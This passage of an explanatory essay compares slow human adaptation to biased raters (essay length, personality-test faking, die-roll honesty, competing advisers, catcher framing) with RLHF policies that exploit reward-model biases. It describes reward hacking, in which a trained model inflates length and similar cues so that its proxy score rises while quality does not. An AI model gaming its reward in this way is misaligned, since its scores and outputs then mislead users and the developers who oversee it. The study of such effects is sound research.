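# Slow human adaptation versus gradient search in exploiting evaluator biases

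## What separates a person from a trained model when both face a biased rater?

Rater bias is the part of a rating that reflects a feature of the work more than its quality warrants. Teachers, examiners, recruiters and peer reviewers can all be swayed by features such as length, fluency and confidence. Most of the research concerns people, such as students, lecturers, advisers and job applicants. But by 2019 developers had begun to train language models (the systems behind chatbots) on human judgements of their answers, so rater bias can now also affect how a model writes. How far the findings on people apply to models, in size as well as direction, depends on how differently a person and a model respond to the same rater.

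Suppose a student and a language model both face a grader who favours longer answers. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, analysed 2,389 English essays that upper secondary students in Germany and Switzerland each wrote in thirty minutes. Trained raters scored the essays from 0 to 5. The essays averaged 311 words, with a standard deviation of 82, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.72. After adjusting for students' proficiency in English, one standard deviation of extra length went with 0.41 standard deviations of extra score, or about 0.3 points for 82 words. If that difference were entirely a reward for length, a student who added forty words might gain about 0.15 points.

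In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to answer questions, using an automatic score that predicted which answers people would prefer. Its answers averaged 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) before training and 230 afterwards, and the two ranges of length hardly overlapped. The score rose, but the researchers estimated that only 2% of the rise came from anything other than length.

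Here, a performer is a person whose work someone rates, and a policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A cue is an observable feature of a performance that raters respond to. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists several that automatic judges of text tend to over-reward: length, bullet points and numbered lists, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. Quality is whatever the rater sets out to judge, and the proxy is what is measured and rewarded instead. For a student, the proxy is a grade, while for the model in training it is another model's output.

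### From human judgements to a trained policy

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the version that became the standard reference in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first had a team of about 40 contractors write examples of good answers, then trained OpenAI's model GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the starting policy.

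The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Developers can also ask for ratings on a fixed scale, but rankings are more common, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The researchers then fitted a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The fitting procedure adjusts it until the differences between its numbers match the contractors' choices as well as possible, under the assumption that

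P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores should split the contractors evenly, and an answer that scores one unit higher should win about 73% of the time. This formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If the contractors lean towards the longer of two equally good answers, a reward model that adds points for length will predict their choices better than one that doesn't, so the bias becomes part of the score.

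The last stage, policy optimization, changes the policy's parameters step by step to make higher-scored outputs more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 31,000 prompts. The policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO adjusted the policy, all without human labels. Every update pushes the policy towards cues that the reward model rewards.

One term in the objective holds the policy back. RLHF maximizes

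average reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained policy's distribution has moved from its starting point. To compute it, one draws answers from the trained policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and averages. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The KL penalty charges for this divergence, and β sets the price. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026.

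A reward model's scores are trustworthy only for answers somewhat like those it learned from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave much the same reason. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert points out that this differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its task, while an overoptimized model does get better at earning the score, but a higher score no longer means it is closer to the goal.

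Best-of-n sampling also selects for high scores, but without changing any parameters. It draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This usually shifts the distribution of outputs less than PPO does.

Training methods have grown more complicated since 2022. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and much of the reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a rater's taste matters less. AI systems also make some of the judgements that humans used to make, in proportions that the companies do not publish. Where quality cannot be checked mechanically, the basic method remains the same: a human or AI system judges outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and training shifts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

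### Sensitivity and displacement

How much a bias pays depends on two quantities. Sensitivity is how much a rating changes when a cue rises by one standard deviation and quality stays fixed. It is a fact about the rater. Displacement is how far a performer or a policy moves the cue from its ordinary level, again in standard deviations of ordinary variation. It is a fact about whoever receives the rating. As a first approximation,

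gain from the bias = sensitivity × displacement.

Suppose a rater's score rises by 0.2 points for each standard deviation increase in a cue. A person who raises the cue by half a standard deviation gains 0.1 points, while a trained model that raises it by four standard deviations gains 0.8, eight times as much from the same bias. If the rater were half as sensitive to the cue when scoring the model, the model would still gain 0.4 points, four times as much as the person.

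Displacement is a change in a writer's behavior, which is easy to confuse with differences that already exist between people. The longest essay in the data of Fleckenstein and colleagues ran to 727 words, about five standard deviations above the average. That distance is not necessarily displacement, because the writer may simply have been fast, with no thought of what the raters liked. Measuring displacement requires knowing what the same person writes when length earns nothing extra, or comparing groups with and without the incentive. This is easier for a policy, since the starting policy is still there to sample from. A model's answers to one kind of prompt may also vary less in length than the essays of a few thousand students, and a shift of the same number of words would then count for more standard deviations in the model. A fair comparison has to use the same scale for both.

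A third quantity, the exploited share, is the gain a performer takes from a bias divided by the gain that was available. If the student could have moved two standard deviations within the time limit, the available gain was 0.4 points, and a student who gained 0.1 points had an exploited share of one quarter.

Sensitivity is hard to measure from ordinary work because cue and quality tend to rise together. A longer essay may well be a better one, since an argument needs some space. Fleckenstein and colleagues could not fully separate length from quality in their large sample, so their figure of 0.3 points per standard deviation probably includes some legitimate credit. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing only the cue. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) did this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, using ten reviews of papers at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference.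 They padded the reviews with repeated headings, copied abstracts and other filler, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to judge either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also scored 0.83 points higher on "coverage", a separate five-point item about whether the review dealt with everything it should, although they covered nothing new.

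No performer in that experiment had to discover the bias or decide to exploit it, because the researchers padded the reviews themselves. Most of the original reviews were between 200 and 300 words long, and the padding added several times the spread in their lengths. This kind of study can provide a good deal of evidence about what a determined optimizer would gain. A study of what students or applicants do of their own accord may find a far smaller gain, even with an equally biased rater.

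A human study "understates" the effect here only in the sense that its performers hardly changed their behavior, so their gains imply too small an effect. The study may still measure the rater's sensitivity well. In the worked example, a researcher could correctly report that the bias is worth 0.2 points per standard deviation and that performers gained 0.1 points from it. But a reader who takes 0.1 as the likely gain for a trained policy will underestimate it by a factor of eight.

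### The claim and its difficulties

The claim to test is that human studies often understate how much a rater's bias affects a trained model. It assumes that people discover such biases late and exploit them only partly, while policy optimization pushes a rewarded cue much further. Both assumptions are empirical, and either may fail in some settings. For example, people who compete for a place or pay for coaching may change their behavior by much more than half a standard deviation.

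Even if both premises hold, the multiplication may fail because it assumes that sensitivity stays the same however far the cue moves. That requires a straight response curve (the rating, or the quality, as a function of the level of a cue), and real curves may flatten or turn down. A reader who prefers 300 words to 200 need not prefer 3,000 to 300. Padding added roughly 0.11 points per hundred words in the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, while the essay data imply about 0.36. The scales, raters and tasks differ, so the comparison proves little, but a flattening curve would produce a gap in this direction, and so would real quality mixed into the essay figure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about reward models. It defines a model's reliance on a cue relative to a particular set of outputs, and shows that reliance measured on ordinary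 outputs can differ from reliance on the outputs an optimized policy produces.

The student and the policy may also face different raters. A person grades the student, while a reward model fitted to human judgements scores the policy, and the two can differ in sensitivity. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tilt towards longer responses in one set of human preference data. Singhal and colleagues also found that preferred answers in their data were only slightly more often the longer ones, yet their reward model's scores for question answering correlated with length at 0.72. If a reward model exaggerates the human bias, a human study understates the effect for a reason unrelated to how much people adapt. Human raters also differ from one another. When Fleckenstein and colleagues gave 84 trainee teachers essays whose professional scores were balanced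 across short, medium and long texts, the trainees preferred the shorter ones, so a policy trained on their judgements might have learned to be brief.

Raters may also adapt. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons on the latest policy and fit a new reward model, which gives people a chance to object if answers have become bloated. In their own project, most comparisons came from policies trained only by imitation, so the contractors judged relatively few answers of the kind that optimization produced.

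Finally, how far training moves a policy is partly the developer's choice. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of the KL penalty, average length rose from 100 tokens to 120, compared with 230 under the ordinary setting, but the gain in reward also fell from 0.82 to 0.20. Penalizing one cue can also change the policy in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training and got shorter answers, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A policy may therefore change little on the cue that a human study measured while changing a lot on another that nobody tracked.

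## How soon and how fully do people exploit a rater's bias?

To exploit a rater's bias, a person must first discover it, then be willing and able to act on it. Discovery can take a long time. Suppose a student suspects that a teacher favours long essays, and tests this by writing some essays at the usual length and others forty words longer. Scores also vary with the topic, how well the student writes that day and the teacher's mood, so the student needs to write many essays before they can detect any effect of length.

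### How many ratings it takes to notice a bias

Let *d* be the difference between the average ratings of the two versions, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings within each version. If the student collects *n* ratings of each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) in the same units. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

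n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 16 / d² ratings of each version.

A bias of d = 0.2 therefore takes about 400 ratings of each version, or 800 in all. A bias of 0.5 takes 64 of each, and a bias of 0.8 takes 25.

In the essays that Fleckenstein and colleagues analysed, forty extra words were associated with a score about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A student writing one essay a week would need more than fifteen years to confirm a bias of that size. One student's scores probably vary less than a large group's, so the same bias would be larger in standard deviations and quicker to confirm. Even a bias of 0.5 standard deviations would take about two and a half years to confirm.

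University teachers receive ratings infrequently. Marsh and Hocevar (1991), in *Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness*, followed 195 teachers at a large private US university from 1976 to 1988. Students rated 6,024 of their classes, an average of 30.9 per teacher. After thirteen years, a teacher who split those classes evenly between two teaching styles would have about fifteen class averages for each, enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation but not much less.

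These teachers had good reason to want high ratings, because the university required student evaluations for tenure and promotion, yet their ratings hardly changed. Once Marsh and Hocevar allowed for differences between teachers, time explained no more than a quarter of one percent of the variation in any of the eleven scores they examined, and the slight trend in the overall ratings was downward. Teachers who began the period with little experience showed the same flat pattern as veterans. If teachers had steadily learned what pleases students, their ratings should have risen, though some teachers may have exploited a bias before 1976, or gained from one while their teaching got worse.

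Jobseekers get even less information, because most learn only whether an employer wants to interview them. *How do jobseekers search for jobs?* (Dalton and Groen, 2020) uses a 2018 survey in which unemployed Americans reported an average of 13.67 applications and 1.93 interviews over two months. Roughly one application in six led to an interview. If some feature of an application raised that chance to one in four, a jobseeker would need about 370 applications with the feature and 370 without it to detect the change with the same confidence. At the average rate, sending that many would take nine years.

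Applicants also seem to learn little from rejection alone. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, describe a 2007 study in which Hogan and colleagues gave rejected applicants the same kind of personality test six months later, under the same conditions. The applicants' scores rose only trivially. Hogan and colleagues concluded that people always present themselves as they wish others to see them, on tests as in daily life. The applicants may also not have known whether they were rejected because of the test, or which answers to change.

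However, a performer doesn't need the researcher's standard of proof used in the formula. After ten ratings of each version, someone who adopts the one with the better average will choose correctly about 67% of the time if d is 0.2, and 87% if d is 0.5. A wrong choice may do little harm. People can also ask colleagues, read marking guides or guess what a rater wants. An institution that promotes the highest-rated performers can spread a style that nobody deliberately adopted.

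A student who tests whether length affects an essay's score has already guessed that it might. If a dozen features could plausibly affect the score, the student has to learn about all of them from the same few essays. A policy in training gets far more feedback, and its reward model, unlike a teacher, gives the same answer the same score every time.

### Fast learning against a predictable opponent

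People can learn an exploit within minutes when feedback is immediate and clear. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) asked 40 people at the University of Sussex to play rock, paper, scissors against a computer, then repeated the experiment with another 40. The computer played unpredictably in some blocks of 90 rounds. In others, it followed a fixed rule on 70% of rounds and played randomly on the rest. In the first experiment, for example, it switched to the move its last one would have beaten, such as from rock to scissors. The players knew only that their opponent would play "in a certain way".

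Players won 49% of rounds against the predictable computer in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 33% by chance. Someone who knew the rule from the start would have won about 80%, by winning every round that followed the rule and a third of the others. This bias was very large compared with those in the grading of student essays. Trying each strategy for about fourteen rounds is enough to tell an 80% chance of winning from a 33% chance, so 90 rounds gave players ample time to find the bias.

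Even so, the players took only about a third of the available gain (34% in the first experiment and 30% in the second). These averages include the rounds they spent learning, so the share was probably higher by the end of a block. Players also differed a good deal. In the first experiment, 17 of the 40 did significantly better than chance in both of their blocks against the predictable computer, while eight did so in neither. In the second experiment, 18 did so in both blocks and ten in neither.

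In their second experiment, Sundvall and Dyson paid players ten pence per point in half of the blocks, but this made no detectable difference to how well they played. The previous result mattered more, with players choosing the best move 60% of the time after a win, 50% after a draw and 43% after a loss. If this carries over to other kinds of feedback, people may learn least from disappointing ratings.

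### When someone explains the scoring

Experimenters can largely spare people from having to discover how the scoring works by telling them. König, Jansen and Lüscher Mathieu (2017) did this in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, with 187 Swiss management assistants who had signed up for a two-hour course on how companies select staff. The researchers studied faking, or deliberately giving answers that make a good impression.

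The participants read a job advertisement from a fictitious company that wanted someone conscientious, outgoing, agreeable, even-tempered and open to new challenges. These qualities match the "Big Five" traits that many personality tests measure. They then answered a 60-item questionnaire as if applying for the job, rating their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The best 5% would receive 50 Swiss francs, or about $52.

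Everyone read that "strongly agree" was the best answer to a statement about a desirable trait. A randomly chosen group of 93 also read that testers average the answers for each trait, after reversing the scores of statements worded the other way. The other 94 read about other kinds of test and about online testing instead. The two sets of instructions differed by only two paragraphs. Half an hour later, everyone answered the questionnaire again, this time honestly. The researchers measured faking as the gap between a person's score as an applicant and the score predicted from their honest answers.

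| Trait | Effect of the explanation on faking (d) | Average score as applicant, uninformed and informed | Share reaching the maximum, uninformed and informed | Room above the uninformed average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.48 | 4.33 and 4.53 | 2.1% and 12.9% | 1.6 |
| Extraversion | 0.31 | 3.78 and 3.96 | 0% and 0% | 3.1 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 3.85 and 3.98 | 0% and 0% | 2.7 |
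| Emotional stability | 0.15 | 4.04 and 4.19 | 0% and 3.2% | 1.7 |
| Openness | 0.15 | 3.43 and 3.50 | 0% and 0% | 3.6 |

The explanation increased faking on conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness. The effects on emotional stability and openness were too small to be statistically significant. The effect on conscientiousness was medium-sized, which is impressive for two paragraphs of text. König and colleagues note that earlier studies had needed training or video coaching to produce similar effects.

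But the informed participants still missed most of the possible gain. On conscientiousness they scored 0.20 points higher than the uninformed group, which was 0.67 points below the top of the scale, so the explanation closed about 30% of the gap. On the other four traits it closed between 4% and 16%. Nobody in either group reached the maximum on extraversion, agreeableness or openness, although the advertisement had asked for all three and the participants knew which answer scored best.

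The experiment may understate how much false beliefs hold back ordinary applicants, because even the uninformed group had read that "strongly agree" was the best answer. Applicants outside the laboratory often believe something else. In interviews that König and two other researchers published in 2012, some said companies might prefer answers in the middle of the scale, since strong opinions could look obstinate. Others thought the test checked whether they answered consistently. Someone who believes this and has answered one question honestly may hesitate to exaggerate on a similar one.

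König and colleagues suggest several reasons why the informed participants held back. They may not have recognised the desirable answer to every question, they may have considered faking wrong, and Swiss applicants may fake less than others. The participants were not competing for a real job, so the results might have been different in an actual application.

### Gains that people leave untaken

In die-rolling experiments, participants know which report pays most and can make it without skill or effort. Each person rolls a die in private and receives money in proportion to the number they report. Researchers cannot catch an individual liar, but honest reports from a large group should be spread evenly over the six numbers. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, including versions with coins and with balls drawn from an urn. The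 data covered 270,616 decisions by 44,390 people, about half of them students, in 47 countries.

To compare studies with different payments, the researchers put every report on a common scale. For reports that pay at least as much as honesty does on average,

standardized report = (payoff − average honest payoff) / (maximum payoff − average honest payoff).

A similar formula gives values from 0 down to −1 for lower payoffs. With a fair die or coin, the average standardized report is the group's exploited share. It would be 0 if everyone told the truth and 1 if everyone claimed the best result.

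The average was 0.234, so people took less than a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. If the best report paid $1, they would take home about 62 cents on average, compared with 50 cents for an honest group.

Higher stakes hardly changed this. The amount people could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. An extra dollar was associated with a fall of 0.005 in the standardized report when Abeler and colleagues compared studies, and with a rise of 0.003 when they compared treatments within a study. Some participants reported up to 50 times, and repetition was associated with lower reports. There was no better strategy to learn in this setting, but experience also did not reduce people's reluctance.

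Many people who lied apparently claimed less than they could have. In almost all the treatments with six possible results, participants reported the second-highest result more often than chance would produce, so some of them must have lied but passed up a larger payment that was just as easy to claim.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see whether a report was true. Although a double-blind procedure ensured that lying would have no practical consequences, people exaggerated less than when nobody could check. In another experiment, the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws in an urn from 10% to 60%, and the proportion of people who lied upwards rose by almost 30 percentage points. A high report looks less suspicious when many honest people make one too. The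 only tested explanations that fitted all the results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

### Real applicants and people told to fake

Job applicants have more than a few dollars at stake and must work out for themselves what the employer wants. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern changed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate the traits they consider relevant. They can apparently guess which answers the rater will reward without any feedback.

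Applicants might really be more conscientious than other people, though. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once when little depended on it. They too found that people scored moderately higher as applicants. The average effects included 0.44 for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness, according to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026). The difference was larger when people took the test as applicants first.

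To estimate how much people could fake their answers if they tried, Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) combined experiments in which researchers told participants to make a good impression. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, report the 1999 averages alongside those of three meta-analyses of real applicants.

| Comparison | Average shift (d) |
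|---|---|
| People told to fake, against a separate honest group (Viswesvaran and Ones) | 0.50 |
| The same people told to fake and told to be honest (Viswesvaran and Ones) | 0.70 |
| Real applicants, against non-applicants (Birkeland and colleagues) | 0.30 |
| Real applicants, against non-applicants (Hooper) | 0.53 |
| Real applicants, against non-applicants (Salgado) | 0.70 |

Birkeland and colleagues' figure suggests that real applicants faked about 60% as much as people told to fake, in studies that compared those people with a separate honest group. The averages from Hooper and Salgado don't show applicants holding back in this way. The studies cover different tests, jobs and traits, so the evidence that real applicants hold back more than experimental participants is mixed.

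However, even when a researcher asked people to shift their scores, they shifted them by only half to seven tenths of a standard deviation. In the data from König and colleagues, the uninformed participants had already answered as applicants, but their average was still between 1.6 and 3.6 standard deviations below the maximum score.

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their positive attributes. If those applicants alone had produced the average shift of 0.45 standard deviations in conscientiousness, their scores would have shifted by about 1.4 standard deviations on average. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) gives a higher proportion, concluding that most applicants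 fake at least to some degree in interviews. If more applicants fake, each needs to exaggerate less, on average, to produce the same overall shift.

### Why people stop short

People hold back partly because they have false beliefs about scoring. In the Swiss experiment, correcting one of these beliefs raised faking on conscientiousness by about half a standard deviation, but most participants still fell well short of the maximum.

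Honesty probably accounts for much of the rest when exploiting the bias requires a lie. The die-rolling participants had no false beliefs to correct and could easily make the best report, yet they gave up three quarters of the gain. The personality-test results also fit this explanation. Tett and Simonet distinguish fraudulent faking, in which people give answers opposite to what they believe about themselves, from exaggeration, which they describe as, in most cases, "polishing the truth". Someone who exaggerates starts from an honest answer and shifts it somewhat, like a person who rolls a three and reports a five.

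Fear of detection is harder to separate from honesty, since people may care about their reputation even if nobody can punish them. But warnings do reduce faking, by d = 0.31 in a 2025 meta-analysis by Moon and colleagues, according to ITB Academic Tests. Detection methods are not very reliable, so some applicants may be holding back because they overestimate the risk of being caught. Part of the effect may also come from warnings reminding people that faking is wrong or defeats the purpose of the test.

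Skill matters when it is hard to see which answer scores higher. In a forced-choice test, people have to choose between statements that sound equally desirable, such as "I am a reliable team player" and "I am an effective problem-solver", so they cannot simply agree with everything. Martínez and Salgado cite a study by Christiansen and colleagues in which faking raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations on an ordinary test but only 0.26 on a forced-choice one. The participants had just as much reason to fake on both, so the difference suggests that many could not tell which answer would score higher. Some other studies found little difference between the formats, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

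Effort hardly matters in these experiments, because ticking "strongly agree" takes no longer than ticking "agree", and reporting a six is as easy as reporting a two. But writing a longer essay takes effort. At the average pace of the students whom Fleckenstein and colleagues studied, one extra standard deviation of length would take another eight minutes, and four would take another half hour, which the students did not have. A model can produce the extra words with little computing time.

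### From dice and questionnaires to human judges

The exploited share of 23% in the die-rolling studies is not a general estimate for rater biases, because participants had to lie to raise their payoff, whereas a student can add a paragraph without lying. Reluctance to lie should restrain people much less when the cue is length, layout or fluent prose. It may matter more when the cue is confidence, since an adviser who claims to be certain despite having doubts is misreporting a belief. Students who were certain that their teacher rewarded length might take far more than a quarter of the gain before they ran out of time or ideas.

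The die-rolling studies also leave out difficulties that a student would face. Participants know the payment rule exactly, and the reward keeps rising up to the highest number, whereas a human reader may notice padding and mark it down. Abeler and colleagues avoided tasks in which another person responds to the report or checks it, in order to isolate the motives for telling the truth. Their results are therefore good evidence about honesty but provide little evidence about how people adapt to a judge.

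Self-report tests are somewhat more like judged work. Applicants have to infer what an employer values, and the score can affect a decision that matters to them. But the scoring formula is fixed, and nobody assesses how convincing the answers are. The scale also has a maximum, which limits how much people can raise their scores. That limit probably explains little of the restraint in the Swiss experiment, where hardly anyone reached the maximum, but it would matter for people who started with high scores. An essay has no comparable limit on length, though a time limit can have a similar effect.

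Student ratings of teachers come from human judges and can affect careers, so the flat ratings in Marsh and Hocevar's study are particularly relevant. However, the study tracked the ratings, not any cue that might have raised them. A teacher could have become more entertaining each year without getting higher ratings, if students came to expect more or the teaching got worse in other ways.

Interviews also involve a human judge, but applicants have to perform as well as choose an answer. Someone who invents an achievement must describe it convincingly and stay consistent when the interviewer asks for details. An applicant with about one interview a month gets few chances to practise this. ITB Academic Tests suggests that applicants also have less incentive to fake answers on a questionnaire if they know that an interviewer may ask about them.

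## Does competition push people further than they go alone?

The applicants, students and teachers discussed so far mostly adapted alone. But a rater's bias can change a whole profession without anyone in it noticing the bias. If clients hire confident advisers and drop hesitant ones, the remaining advisers will be more confident on average, even if none of them changed. Newcomers may then copy the survivors, and coaches may teach what the survivors do. So perhaps we should compare a policy with thousands of people who compete for years, not with one student.

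Selection can work even if performers don't understand what raters reward, but it can be slow. Suppose a cue has a correlation of 0.2 with ratings, and the lowest-rated tenth of performers leave each year. The average rating of those who stay is 0.195 standard deviations above the old average, so their average level of the cue is about 0.04 standard deviations higher (0.2 × 0.195). If newcomers resemble the survivors and vary as much as the original group did, the cue will take about 25 years to rise by one standard deviation, or about six years if half of the performers leave each year. Coaching and imitation can speed this up, and so can rivalry if it makes people change their own behavior.

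### Advisers who compete for clients

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested whether competition makes advisers exaggerate their confidence. In the first experiment, advisers competed to sell advice. In the second, each adviser was paired with one customer. Advisers were overconfident in both experiments, and overconfidence helped them sell, but competition made them more overconfident. In a third experiment, competition still had this effect when some advisers were better than others.

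New Scientist described what seems to be the same work in 2009, in a report reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers grew more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice.

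The same advisers changed their behavior within eight rounds, so none had to go out of business for this to happen. They probably changed because competition changed what they needed to do. A lone adviser only has to seem confident enough to be worth paying, but an adviser competing with three others has to seem more confident than they do. If all four raise their stated confidence equally, they can end up claiming far more than they know, even though none of them sells more than before.

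In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Eight rounds is a short time for reputations to form, and buyers might punish errors more heavily in a market that lasted for years.

### Catchers who influence umpires

Baseball has a much longer record, and cameras now measure quality independently of the judge. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire should call it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. Strikes help the pitcher. The catcher crouches in front of the umpire and can make a borderline pitch look more like a strike by the way he catches it, which is called framing. Here the rating is the umpire's call, quality is where the pitch went, and the cue is how the catcher moves his glove and body.

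Catchers knew about framing long before anyone could measure it. The Ringer's *On the Margins* (2018) traces references to it to at least the 1950s. In 1982, an instruction manual for the Milwaukee Brewers advised catchers to move their bodies as little as possible and their hands smoothly. But nobody could work out how many runs a catcher's framing saved until 2008, when a camera system called PITCHf/x began recording the location of pitches in every major-league park.

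Mike Fast, an analyst writing for Baseball Prospectus in 2011, used these data to compare catchers who had worked with the same pitchers. He estimated that José Molina had saved his teams 73 runs since 2007 by getting extra strikes, while Ryan Doumit had lost his team 66. Ten runs are worth roughly one win. Fast also watched videos of a few of the best and worst catchers. Doumit dropped his head on 11 of 12 borderline pitches, as if following the ball into his glove, while Molina did so on only 2 of 10. On the 32 pitches that these catchers otherwise received steadily, the head drop predicted the umpire's call 31 times. The sample was small and Fast chose it himself, but it suggests that an easily visible habit was losing some teams many strikes.

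In 2008, the gap between the best and worst teams at pitch framing was still more than 90 runs, or about nine wins a season. After half a century of competition, many teams remained far behind the best, even though everyone wanted to win and coaches knew the basic technique.

One reason is that umpires' calls are a noisy measure of technique. A full-time catcher has about 7,000 chances to frame a pitch each season, according to The Hardball Times' *Pitch Framing Was Doomed From the Start*. If he used one technique for half of them and another for the rest, the smallest difference he could detect in the share called strikes, by the standard of proof used for the student's essays, would be about three percentage points. Molina's advantage was about three extra strikes per hundred called pitches. Without knowing where each pitch went, a catcher would therefore need a full season of records to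 confirm even an advantage as large as Molina's.

Selection was also weak because teams wanted other skills. Doumit was a good hitter, which helped him keep his job. Teams did sometimes reward framing without measuring it, as when they gave the weak-hitting Brad Ausmus an 18-year career. Max Marchi, also writing for Baseball Prospectus, estimated that Ausmus's framing was worth about one win a season. In Marchi's estimates, which went back to 1988 and relied on umpires' calls without pitch locations, a typical catcher's framing varied by no more than two runs a season over his career, with a slight peak at about 25. Molina and Ausmus kept improving, but most catchers apparently learned little from experience.

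Adaptation sped up once teams could measure framing. The Houston Astros hired Fast in early 2012, and other teams began coaching their catchers in framing. Tyler Flowers of the Atlanta Braves told The Ringer that he started working on his framing after a television graphic of the best framers left him out. He studied videos of the leaders, changed his stance, and from 2015 was more than twice as effective per pitch as before. After each game, he could look up every pitch and see how often umpires call a pitch like that a strike. This feedback separates the catcher's influence from the quality of the pitch. Students and jobseekers can't get a similar breakdown from a grade or a rejection letter.

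Catchers who didn't improve began to lose their places. One general manager said that really bad framers no longer got major-league jobs. The gap between catchers narrowed, but the umpires were changing at the same time, as FanGraphs' *Pitch Framing Is Evolving Along With the Strike Zone* points out.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst teams, in runs | Nearly 90 (2011) | Just over 60 (2012) | The Ringer |
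| Gap between best and worst teams, in extra strikes | 964 (2011) | 437 (2016) | The Hardball Times |
| Average advantage of the ten best catchers, in runs per full season | 30 (2011) | Just over 20 (2015 and 2016) | The Hardball Times |
| Share of pitches inside the zone called strikes | 74.7% (2008) | 87.3% (2018) | The Ringer |
| Most strikes any catcher got on pitches well outside the zone | 300 (2008) | 21 (2022) | FanGraphs |

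If the ten best catchers in 2016 were as good as the ten best in 2011, and umpires had not changed, the average catcher must have gained about ten runs a season, closing a third of the gap to the leaders in five years. That is much faster than any improvement that seems to have happened before 2008.

However, umpires now receive grades based on the tracking data, and they have become more accurate on pitches both inside and outside the zone. This would shrink the leaders' advantage even if other catchers had learned nothing, and FanGraphs could not separate the two causes. Catchers now lose fewer strikes on pitches inside the zone, but they also gain fewer on pitches outside it. In 2009, Molina got a strike on 39% of the pitches just outside the zone, more than anyone else, but on only 71% of those just inside it, which would have been the worst rate in the league by 2022. By then, pitches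 inside the zone accounted for 83% of the value of framing, up from 73% in 2010. Competition therefore taught catchers, in large part, how to get correct calls.

Framing still mattered in 2025, when Major League Baseball's *Catcher Framing* page credited the best catcher with 25 runs saved and the worst with 13 lost. In 2026, eighteen years after the first full season of pitch tracking, the league began letting teams challenge an umpire's call. A camera system settles each challenge in about 15 seconds, as Porat-Gibsh (2026) explains in *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?* Teams get two challenges a game, so most calls still stand. TSN's *What we’ve learned so far about ABS* (2026) found that early in the season, the top 30 framers were saving nearly 20% fewer runs per inning than the top 30 had in 2025. Over the full season, the cameras overturned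 54% of challenged calls, according to Blum (2026) in *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*.

### Tests and targets that follow a formula

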